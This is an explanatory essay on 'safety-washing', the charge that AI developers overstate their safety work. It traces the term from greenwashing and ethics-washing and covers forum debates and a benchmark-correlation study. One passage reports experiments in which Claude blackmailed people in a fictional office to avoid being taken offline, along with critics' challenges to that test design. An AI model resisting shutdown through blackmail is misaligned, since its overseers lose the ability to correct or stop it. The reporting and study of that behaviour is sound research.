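# Safety-washing as a charge against AI company safety publications

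## What does "safety-washing" mean, and where did the term come from?

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting a company, product or piece of work as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. The term, also spelled "safetywashing", is modeled on "greenwashing", an older term for misleadingly presenting a company as good for the environment. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry apply it mainly to the safety publications of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

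There are few frontier developers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded the best-known ones on safety, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

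The charge concerns three kinds of publication. A strategy essay, often signed by the chief executive, explains how the company thinks advanced AI could go well and what it plans to do about it. It is meant to persuade staff, customers and legislators. A frontier safety framework is a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and what the company will do if a model has them, so that the company commits to a response before it finds them. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards so that outsiders can judge the model.

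AI companies make most of their safety promises in their frameworks. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) lists three main ones. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI brought out its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal chiefly with biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control over AI. The promises usually take an if-then form (if a model reaches this capability, we add that safeguard or stop), so a great deal can depend on the conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the circumstances in which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. In the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic promises delay as needed "unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and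 Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead.

An outsider can check little of this directly. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, grades its own compliance and can revise the rules when it likes, as The AI Downside complains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection, calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information, so the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". Anyone who accuses a company of safety-washing is making a claim about what such an auditor would find, and most accusers have had to guess at that from outside.

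### What the charge alleges

*From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) traces the word "greenwashing" to the biologist Jay Westerveld, who coined it in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to save water by reusing their towels. The cards in the bathrooms suggested that the hotels cared about the planet, but on Westerveld's account they cared about reducing their laundry bills, which did fall.

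That small case has the same three elements as the larger charge: the company creates an impression, the reality falls short of it, and the company benefits. In the AI version, the impression might be that a developer would hold back a dangerous model. In reality, hardly anyone there might work on the problem, or the rule might have an exception broad enough to allow the release anyway. The company might benefit by gaining customers' trust, attracting recruits who would otherwise have refused the job, or persuading legislators to leave the industry alone.

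Safety-washing requires both an impression of care and conduct that falls short of it. A developer that openly declares it will do nothing about safety may be reckless, but it is not safety-washing. If a company is as careful as it appears, its publications are advertising. The benefit to the company is the weakest evidence for the charge, because nearly every company gains by looking careful, including those that are careful.

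Scholars disagree on how to define greenwashing, as the table of definitions compiled by Seele and Schultz shows. Guo and colleagues (2017) require only poor environmental performance and positive communication about it. Marquis and colleagues (2016) describe firms that disproportionately reveal their better indicators to obscure a worse overall record, which a firm could do without publishing a false figure. Seele and Gatti (2017) require that someone outside the organisation accuse it over a misleading green message. Many of these scholars also assume a deliberate strategy, and whether safety-washing requires one is a separate question.

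A charge of lying is narrower than one of safety-washing, because it alleges that the speaker knew a particular statement was false. A company can safety-wash using only accurate statements, by publishing the tests its model passed and omitting the others. In practice, people make both charges at once. Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to staff about OpenAI's new deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many comments by its chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies". To defend "mendacious" and "straight up lies", Amodei would need to identify particular statements and show evidence of what the speaker knew. "Safety theater" alleges that the measures are for show, which could be true even if every statement about them were accurate. It also matters that Amodei ran a competitor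 whose own dealings with the Pentagon had just broken down.

Safety-washing is different from having a bad plan. If a company honestly describes a method that will fail, the objection to it is technical. A sound plan can still be safety-washing if the company has no intention of staffing it. The distinction is hard to draw in AI because experts have no agreed method for making advanced systems safe. One early commenter feared that the term would be used to attack anyone with a different approach.

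Critics sometimes make the charge without using the word "safety-washing". When Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging the industry to slow down, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called its solutions "relatively toothless" and found no substantive indication that Anthropic was reining in its own model development. Legum uses "smokescreen" to mean much the same thing as "safety-washing", an alarming essay that obscures business as usual. The article also reports that Amodei had asked for specific measures, namely outside evaluators with continuing access, common safety standards and government regulation.

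### Ethics-washing

The charge of ethics-washing came after greenwashing and before safety-washing. Common from about 2018, it holds that a technology company displays ethics principles in place of changing its conduct or accepting regulation. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, one of the founding texts on ethics-washing, Wagner (2018) observed that policy makers all agreed something must be done about technology but could not say what. Ethics was the easy option, and it had become the new name for industry self-regulation. A footnote to the word "ethics-washing" in the paper's full title credits Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, so the term was in spoken use before Wagner published it.

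Wagner's example comes from a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told the audience how ethically the company was acting. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis, which she understood to be the British government's fault. The anecdote rests on Wagner's report of one panel, though published work on the data scandal already existed by then.

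Wagner did not want to throw ethics out. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling a "thick" commitment from a "thin" one:

- early and regular participation by outside stakeholders;
- a mechanism for independent external oversight;
- transparent procedures that show why the company took its decisions;
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing those and leaving out others;
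- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

None of these depends on what anyone at the company sincerely feels. Eight years later, the complaint that frontier developers grade their own frameworks and rewrite them at will roughly matches the second and fourth items on Wagner's list.

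The next year the charge came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. In slides for a European Parliament (2019) meeting on 19 March, he defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policy-making and regulation. Only four of the group's 52 members were philosophers. The slides list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

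The dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would prohibit outright. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry representatives pushed to have the term removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", which anyone can confirm by comparing the drafts. In an opinion piece that April, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. His claim that industry wanted the debate in order to buy time is an interpretation, though his nine months of watching these colleagues give it some weight.

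The hotel saved money on laundry, whereas the technology company in Metzinger's definition benefits by avoiding regulation, and that benefit is now part of what the word means. Seele and Schultz treat this as a main difference between greenwashing and "machinewashing", their name for misleading conduct about ethical AI, because companies can also use machinewashing to lobby covertly and prevent stricter rules.

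In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepted that technology companies were ethics-washing more, but argued that condemning it had led to a habit of "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics and moral philosophy. The worry that such accusations can damage what they are meant to protect is therefore older than the best-known texts on safety-washing.

### Butterflies and application interfaces

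Later writers on safety-washing link to *Safetywashing*, which Adam Scholl posted on 1 July 2022 to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and maybe Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and had not found much. The commenter's memory is plausible, given what was happening to the term "ethics-washing" that same year, but the commenter provided no text from 2018 to support it.

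Scholl begins with an example of greenwashing, a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California, where the El Segundo Blue lives. Scholl writes that Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. In a footnote, Scholl attributes this claim to a book critical of corporations and acknowledges that it might be misleading, but reports having confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Scholl also guesses that hotel towel signs, another example of greenwashing, do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care.

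AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, was attracting more money and attention every year. Scholl argued that as this continued, people would gain more by portraying their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. Scholl proposed the term because people can more easily notice a practice that has a name, and so avoid it.

His first AI example was an unnamed new company that planned to train transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to use every API in the world. An API is the interface through which one program operates another. The company called its plan the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl understood the company to be arguing that the work would gather feedback about people's preferences, and that people often wish AI systems could act in the world more easily. He guessed that the project made things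 worse, since it mainly made AI more capable.

This is thin evidence, as Scholl acknowledged. He had talked to nobody at the company, knew only the copy on its website, and might be missing something. The slogan was public, but Scholl's claim that the company fell short of it rested on a guess about what its research would lead to. If the founders believed their own argument, a sceptic might call the case a bad plan rather than safety-washing. The term still caught on: one reader reported using it at least once every week or two for a year, and new posts were still linking to Scholl's in March 2026.

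Six months after Scholl, on 13 January 2023, Lizka Vaintrob published a fuller treatment, which she had drafted before she noticed Scholl's. She says a company safety-washes when it leads people to believe, wrongly, that its products or activities are safe, or that safety is a high priority for it. Her list of tactics is more practical than anything in Scholl. A company might adopt whichever approach to safety is convenient, or use "safety" to mean other qualities the public wants, such as being unbiased or not hateful. It might set up a safety team and show it off to journalists, but give it little power. It might also promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy. This last tactic is an odd inclusion, since a company that ridicules those worries is hardly presenting itself as taking them seriously.

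Vaintrob named four harms:

- **Confusion.** Terms lose their meaning and groups lose their focus, so that somebody who wants to help the climate ends up campaigning for towel reuse.
- **Accidental harm.** People go to work for a harmful company, or give it money, because they do not know what it does.
- **False security.** Everyone believes that somebody is dealing with the problem, and prepares less than they should.
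- **Thwarted incentive.** A company that can get approval for the label has less reason to pay for the substance.

The last of these is the most serious because it affects companies that are not safety-washing. They pay for precautions and get no more credit than a rival that only published a web page. Vaintrob argues for this but gives no measurements from AI. The closest her post comes to data is a quoted report of a food marketing firm's survey, in which animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The survey doesn't show whether a safety framework or a system card influences corporate customers or senators in the same way. As remedies, she proposed more specific vocabulary (such as "existential safety" for preventing human extinction), outside standards modeled on food certification, and calling out offenders by explaining what is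 wrong with the work they show off. She warned that companies could game the standards too.

The word reached the research literature later in 2023. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors warned organisations against overstating their commitment to safety by exaggerating how well their safety procedures, technical methods and evaluations work. They described organisations that publicise their dedication to safety while very few of their researchers work on improving it, and organisations that present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, better reasoning could be presented as better adherence to human values, because people prefer correct reasoning, even though the main effect is a more powerful system. The word later took on a technical sense based on this second pattern, referring to benchmarks that are said to measure safety but largely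 measure general ability.

The *Overview* also suggests how a critic might better support the charge. It calls for developers to measure safety and capability side by side, and to have at least 30 per cent of their research scientists working on safety. The figure is a rule of thumb (the paper qualifies it with "say"), but an outsider can ask a company how many of its research scientists work on safety, and the company can answer.

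### The second community

Earlier critics who used the term were worried about catastrophe and suspected companies of faking that worry. In November 2023, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology used it to make a very different argument. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he applied it to the meeting that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Dobbe argued that the preoccupation with catastrophe was itself safety-washing because it drew attention away from well-documented harms and human rights violations, and that the world leaders who attended had lent it their legitimacy.

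Dobbe's argument draws on system safety, the engineering discipline that developed around software in aviation and nuclear power. Techniques such as learning from human feedback adjust the model to make its output more acceptable and reliable. But reliable software can still be unsafe, because harm arises from how a system interacts with its users, other machines and its surroundings. Software also becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, or can vouch for its quality. Engineers call this the "curse of flexibility". Models that can do almost anything have this problem by design, so Dobbe concludes that "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron.

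Dobbe concludes that certifying such models would be useless and would help companies keep their products secret. He cites the Peanut Corporation of America as a warning. When its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, the chief executive had staff retest them until a result came back negative. Nine people died, and the chief executive was later sentenced to 28 years in prison. The case shows that a dishonest company can defeat certification, but not that an honest test is uninformative. Dobbe's argument against certification actually depends on the curse of flexibility.

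If Dobbe is right about the oxymoron, then every frontier developer that calls a model safe is overstating, however much it spends and however sincerely it tries. The charge then applies equally to all of them, so it doesn't help distinguish a careful company from a careless one and is closer to an objection to the whole technology. Dobbe also makes a more ordinary accusation of duplicity against OpenAI, writing that it publicly asked politicians for regulation while quietly lobbying against it.

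The two communities' tests give opposite answers. A developer that assigned a third of its scientists to preventing AI from escaping human control would pass the staffing test in the *Overview*, but Dobbe would see that work as adding to a veneer of safety. If the developer put the same effort into making a chatbot less biased, that would be a possible dodge under Vaintrob's list, but much of the AI ethics community would say that the company had finally started on safety.

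Fearnley and Habli (2025) help to explain how this came about in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. In established engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. In discussions of AI, the concept has since come to include systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring software, and existential risk, meaning extinction or a collapse that humanity could not reverse. It now also covers milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Both camps therefore use "safety" in a newer sense than the engineering one. But the definition of "AI safety" that centres on catastrophe is as old as the phrase itself, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), although they argue against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks.

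The disagreement continues. In 2026, after Anthropic amended its safety policy, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her complaint went back to Anthropic's first policy, which she thought focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as a chatbot's everyday errors. A critic who shares Scholl's view could denounce the same amendment for weakening the protection against catastrophe. Anthropic could fully answer one of these charges without addressing the other, so anyone who accuses a company of safety-washing needs to say which kind of safety it is faking.

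### How evidence bears on the charge

Critics usually argue from signs: a vague document, a convenient publication date, a promise that lapsed. A sign supports the charge only as far as it is likelier to come from a company that is washing than from one that is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on that. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. With invented figures:

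- Nine in ten washing companies publish a vague plan, and so do six in ten sincere ones: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.
- Four in ten washing companies quietly drop a test they had promised, and so does one in twenty sincere ones: 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8.

A reader multiplies the starting odds by the ratio to get the new odds. Someone who gave the charge one chance in four (odds of 1 to 3) should move to one in three on seeing the vague plan, or to nearly three in four on learning of the dropped test. Good conduct also counts, though less in this example. If the company runs the test it promised, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and the chance falls from 25 per cent to about 17. Nobody has real figures of this kind for AI companies, but asking for both numbers is still useful, because critics tend to say how often washing companies show a sign and forget how often other companies do. A reader should multiply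 ratios together only for signs that are separate facts. A vague plan is usually hard to falsify because it is vague, so treating these as two signs would count the same evidence twice.

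## Does the charge require bad faith?

A critic who accuses a company of safety-washing may mean that someone there set out to deceive, that the company's incentives biased its research and writing without anyone scheming, or only that the company presented a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whatever anyone intended. Each accusation needs different evidence, and people who argue about the term often have different ones in mind.

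Early writers on the subject did not limit the charge to bad faith. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl thought the central cases of greenwashing involved deception but allowed for sincere participants. Vaintrob's definition depends on the public coming to hold a false belief, which a sincere company could also cause.

### Deliberate deception

To prove deception, a critic has to show that a publication gave a false impression and that someone responsible for it knew this and intended it. Outsiders can sometimes establish the false impression. Knowledge is much harder to establish and usually requires an internal message, a witness, or a test result the company already had when it published a contradictory claim. The peanut company's salmonella retests are a clear example.

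Someone at a company may deceive the public even if its researchers are honest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to commercialise their products. Communications staff who worry about frightening the public or helping a competitor can thwart even well-intentioned researchers. Suppose a company's scientists complete ten honest studies and the communications team holds back the three most alarming. Whether this is deception depends on the team's motive, since a team that was only protecting trade secrets would have produced the same misleading record without intending to.

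*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "align-washing" for a related worry. The post suggests that companies will use their researchers' alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious, and so avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. This accusation is against the company, and the researchers may have done exactly what they said.

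### The argument over the Anthropic fellows

The fullest debate about intent took place on LessWrong in August 2025. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had posted a message urging people to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows are not officially employees, but Anthropic supports them to work full-time with its researchers for six months, to bring more people into safety research.

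A reader replied that two papers from the program's last round were not about safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It included a test for self-preservation, but most of the paper was about other things. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a way to train a model without human labels, by making its answers easier to predict from one another. The reader considered this about as capability-improving as research gets.

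Some people had defended the second paper by saying that its method made a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. The reader looked at the tests behind that claim. TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test, checks whether a model answers correctly on subjects where people hold common misconceptions. Alpaca, the test for helpfulness and harmlessness, consists almost entirely of innocuous requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle, so a model has little opportunity to be harmful.

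A defender of the program argued that even if the reader was right, it didn't matter much. Research often ends up somewhere the researchers did not plan, and the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capability as in safety, so one stray project in six does little damage. Another participant asked whether branding capability research as safety research wasn't a central example of safety-washing, and later added that the researchers had probably not done it on purpose. Most of the discussion after that was about the word "safety-washing".

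One commenter held that safety-washing is intentional by definition, and that "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as "accidental first-degree murder". On this definition, a company advertises its safety because it wants good publicity, and the result is no research, fake research, or safety-themed research by people who mostly don't care about catastrophic risk. The commenter said the program did not fit, because at least four of its six projects were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. Another commenter replied that this was obviously wrong, and that most greenwashing and safety-washing involves no conscious scheming.

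The reply is right that the charge of safety-washing does not require intent, though "obviously" is too strong, given how many scholars of greenwashing assume a deliberate strategy. First-degree murder is one kind of homicide, and the law has other names for killing someone without planning to. The comparison therefore helps only someone who has already decided that "safety-washing" is a word like "murder" rather than "homicide". The commenter's definition doesn't settle the question either, because a company can want good publicity, hire people who care little about catastrophe, and still believe every word of its announcements. Such a company has a motive for looking safe but does not intend to mislead.

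Another defender, who knew several of the papers' authors, asked why the critics did not simply say "bad safety research". This defender considered "safety-washing" a personal attack on the researchers' motives, and very probably a false one. The commenter on the other side objected to the phrase "personal attack", arguing that because people disapprove of personal attacks, the phrase raises the burden of proof for one hypothesis without giving any reason to think it less likely. The defender answered that rude statements were fine if they were correct, and that the hypothesis carried an extra burden of proof because it was complex.

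That answer largely rebuts the complaint about manners, since an accusation can be both insulting and true. But the complaint does show why a critic needs to say whom they are accusing. A critic could reasonably think that Anthropic advertised two papers under the wrong heading without thinking badly of the people who wrote them.

### Tobacco scientists

The commenter who had objected to "personal attack" argued that people would be suspicious in any other industry, for example of "safety researchers" who worked on "cigarette safety" at a major tobacco company. With billions of dollars at stake, the commenter said, people should be equally willing to consider that a safety researcher at an AI company is motivated by money. The commenter had not looked into the two papers and was not accusing their authors of anything.

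The defender thought the analogy failed because tobacco scientists had not usually spent years in a community devoted to the dangers of cigarettes before they joined the company, while the fellows' supervisors had spent years in the equivalent community for AI. If a group like that began to publish papers in favour of cigarettes, some of them might have become corrupt, but they might also just be wrong, perhaps because they lived in a bubble or saw distorted data. If they were safety-washing on purpose, at least a few true believers should have resigned and spoken out. The defender had not heard of this happening at Anthropic, even privately.

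The commenter replied that tobacco statisticians probably also trained under upright professors, and that this had not protected them. To explain the silence, the commenter claimed to know people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would call it safety-washing, but had signed non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce these. The commenter also said that many insiders at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had known it was reckless, but very few had said so in public. Nobody else can check what the unnamed people would say about Anthropic, so their reported views are weak evidence.

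Silence from a company's staff is better evidence against deliberate deception than against bias. People who take part in a deception know about it and could resign over it, so if nobody does, that is some evidence against deception, though less where contracts discourage people from talking. People whose judgement has drifted may have no wrongdoing to report, so their silence is weak evidence about bias. Sincerity is weak evidence about bias too. Years of worrying about AI make a researcher less likely to be running a scheme, but they offer little protection against gradually coming to see things the employer's way.

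People have described something like this bias from the inside. MathiasKB, a commenter on Scholl's post, gave up a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament. He later concluded that he had been looking for something that "looks like contributing to AI safety", even though no company was paying him to make that mistake. Most of the people he met in the field seemed to be making it too. In another thread, on Hubinger's page *evhub's shortform*, a commenter argued that working at Anthropic influences people in ways that are hard to track or avoid, even when they are genuinely trying to do what matters for safety. Both accounts make bias without scheming plausible, but neither measures how common it is.

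The analogy has another weakness. Everybody now knows that cigarettes kill, so the only open question about a tobacco scientist who concluded otherwise is why they made the error. But the people arguing about the fellows did not agree that there had been an error. One of them explained how *Unsupervised Elicitation* might help humans supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to mark. Reliable labels for such tasks cost too much, and a model trained on unreliable ones may learn to exploit the mistakes in them. A method without labels could avoid both problems if good behaviour is the most natural way for a model to extend what it has learned on easy tasks, and if the method finds that extension. The commenter called both conditions sketchy but found the argument fairly plausible overall.

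A comment on Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* notes that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but it is very hard to say objectively that an AI company is doing safety wrong. The tobacco analogy is a good reason to be suspicious of company-funded research, but it cannot show that a given piece of research is bad.

There is also some evidence that the program produced useful work. According to Anthropic, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and this became a key part of the protections for models in ASL-3, one of its higher risk tiers. This is the company's own account, but it includes a specific method and use, so it is more concrete than a general statement of concern.

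### Wrong, or washing?

The defender's best argument was that "this person is wrong" is a simpler explanation than "this person is wrong because of warped motives", so the second should start with a lower probability and needs more evidence. The defender did not object to someone saying that a researcher was probably mistaken, was biased for various reasons, and had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of safety-washing intentionally.

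The argument is correct about probability. "Wrong and biased" can never be more likely than "wrong", because every biased error is also an error. For the same reason, though, the two are not competing explanations. The alternative to bias is an honest mistake, and either could have caused the error. With so much money involved, bias is not an unusual cause. The argument does establish that a critic who has shown a paper to be bad still needs evidence that separates bias from an honest mistake, and one bad paper seldom contains any.

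The defender asked whether "safety-washing" meant useless or harmful work by people who would have done better work outside the company. The commenter on the other side said that wasn't quite it, and defined the term as work so skewed by the company's incentives that its errors are heavily correlated with what benefits the company, or work that is better explained by some process serving those incentives than by a neutral concern about risk. That process could be subconscious and spread across many people. The commenter conceded that this is generally hard to judge.

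But a critic can look for a correlation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 per cent of honest mistakes favour the company, and 90 per cent of biased ones do. One convenient error then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. A reader who initially put the probability of bias at 10 per cent should raise it only to about 17 per cent after one such error and 26 per cent after two. Six in a row would give a combined ratio of about 34 and raise the probability to 79 per cent. So even if both of the disputed fellows' papers were mistakes, and both suited Anthropic, a fair-minded reader would still think bias less likely than not. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the critic has not selected them from a larger set. Mistakes that hurt the company must also be counted.

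Anthropic's researchers have published findings that make the company's models look bad. In one set of experiments, Claude used blackmail in a fictional office to avoid being taken offline. Critics on Hubinger's page complained that the researchers had designed the scenario to produce this result. One critic wrote a new variant without an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, and none of the ten samples showed self-preservation reasoning. If the original design was a mistake, it made the company's product look more dangerous than it is.

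A suspicious reader could reply that alarming results also serve Anthropic, because they make its technology seem powerful and its safety staff seem diligent. That may be true, but if errors in both directions count as evidence of bias, counting them can't distinguish bias from honest error. The critic therefore has to say beforehand which findings would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Another commenter on the same page made a more useful prediction: Hubinger's team, whose job includes finding Anthropic's safety mistakes, might never really challenge the core beliefs behind the company's strategy. On that view, a critic should look for missing research on whether Anthropic ought to be building these models at all, and a frightening result about blackmail is irrelevant.

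Participants in the thread also discussed blame. One half-jokingly proposed "safetywishing" as a name for accidental safety-washing, since people become defensive when accused of bad intent. Another answered that people resist being held morally accountable, and that someone who provides a tobacco company with a fig leaf is responsible for it even after sincerely rationalising the job. In a further reply, a participant compared the situation to a crowded subway car, where a passenger will be sorry if you tell him he has just smashed somebody's food, but only confused if you announce that you are there to hold him accountable. This is sensible advice about persuasion, because a critic can usually show what went wrong long before showing why. It doesn't settle whether the biased researcher deserves blame, though the public is misled to the same extent either way.

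### Capability presented as safety

The remaining version of the charge does not depend on motive, and researchers have tried to test for it. In a comment under Scholl's post in 2022, Dan Hendrycks recommended "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces existential risk. A commenter called Bird Concept compared the sheets to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. Bird Concept expected them to increase safety-washing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to criticize.

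Two years later Hendrycks and a larger group turned to measurement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its main title with Scholl's post, asked whether models get better scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) simply by becoming more capable. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
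2. They used principal component analysis to find the one weighted combination of the twelve along which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, so this single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
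3. They took the same models' scores on each safety benchmark and reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation. A result of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 per cent means the opposite order.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The researchers treated correlations under 40 per cent as low.

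| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
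| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The strongly negative correlations mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons. Repeating the comparison with the amount of computing used to train each model, where it could be estimated, gave similar results. For TruthfulQA the correlation was 83.1 per cent, so a developer could raise its "truthfulness" score largely by training a bigger model.

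The TruthfulQA result only partly supports the complaint about *Unsupervised Elicitation*. It shows what happens across many models, and a method applied to a single model could still improve that model's honesty. A defender of the fellows said in the thread that TruthfulQA was one of these capability-laden benchmarks, but that merely using it in a paper did not amount to safety-washing.

One of the paper's examples shows how the mistake can happen without a dishonest person anywhere. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and a lower total is better. Take a simple version, in which a model always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time. The score is then (p − c)²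 + p(1 − p):

- A modest model claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.
- An overconfident model claims 99 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.098.

An overconfident model can get a better Brier score than a better-calibrated one if it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between Brier scores and accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates calibration error. A company could report an improved Brier score correctly while presenting it as progress on calibration.

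*Safetywashing* also criticises Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety metric, results from the part of the bias benchmark BBQ in which the question gives enough information to settle the answer. BBQ's creators included that part for comparison with the ambiguous questions, and it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. The paper calls DeepMind's use of it a mistake, and the charge applies whether or not the mistake was innocent. The paper describes three ways that capability work comes to be labelled as safety work: a company may want good publicity, readers may assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, and scientists may describe their work in terms of safety to win grants.

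Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Scores assigned by tossing coins would be unrelated to capability and also worthless. A high correlation, in turn, does not rule out a real gain in safety, since a more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods and people may be safer in that respect. The researchers accept this but object that the improvement would have come anyway, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist as models grow. They also point out that the same growth in capability makes misuse more dangerous. A company that reports fewer false answers may therefore be telling the truth, but it is safety-washing if it claims the improvement as an achievement in safety when greater capability explains it.

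The figures come from models of the Llama-3 generation and are now mainly of historical interest. A benchmark's relation to general ability can also change over time. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5 per cent. The paper recommends that developers reassess their benchmarks regularly as training methods change, so a critic of a current model would need to recalculate the correlations.

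### From benchmarks to strategy documents

A critic could do this calculation for a system card, which contains test results, but not for an essay or a frontier safety framework, which has no score. The method also needs dozens of models scored on the same test, and no company has dozens of comparable strategies. Much of a strategy document also consists of promises, and nobody can correlate a promise to delay a dangerous model with anything before such a model exists.

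A reader of a company's strategy document can still ask whether the company would have done the same things without any concern for safety. One of the fellows' defenders worried less about the two papers than about companies portraying techniques their products would need anyway as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, whereas holding back a finished model costs money. Many measures fall in between. Blocking jailbreaks, for example, protects the public but also saves the company from embarrassment. A plan full of commercially useful measures may be a good plan, but the charge applies when the company offers those measures as proof of a special devotion to safety.

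The evidence that a critic needs depends on which accusation the critic is making:

| Version of the charge | What a critic must show | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | A false impression, and records or testimony that someone responsible knew of it and intended it | Evidence that the impression was accurate, or that those responsible believed it |
| Work bent by incentives | Errors and omissions that favour the company more often than honest mistakes would, in a count that includes inconvenient findings | A full count with no such tilt, or the same conclusions from capable researchers who do not share the incentive |
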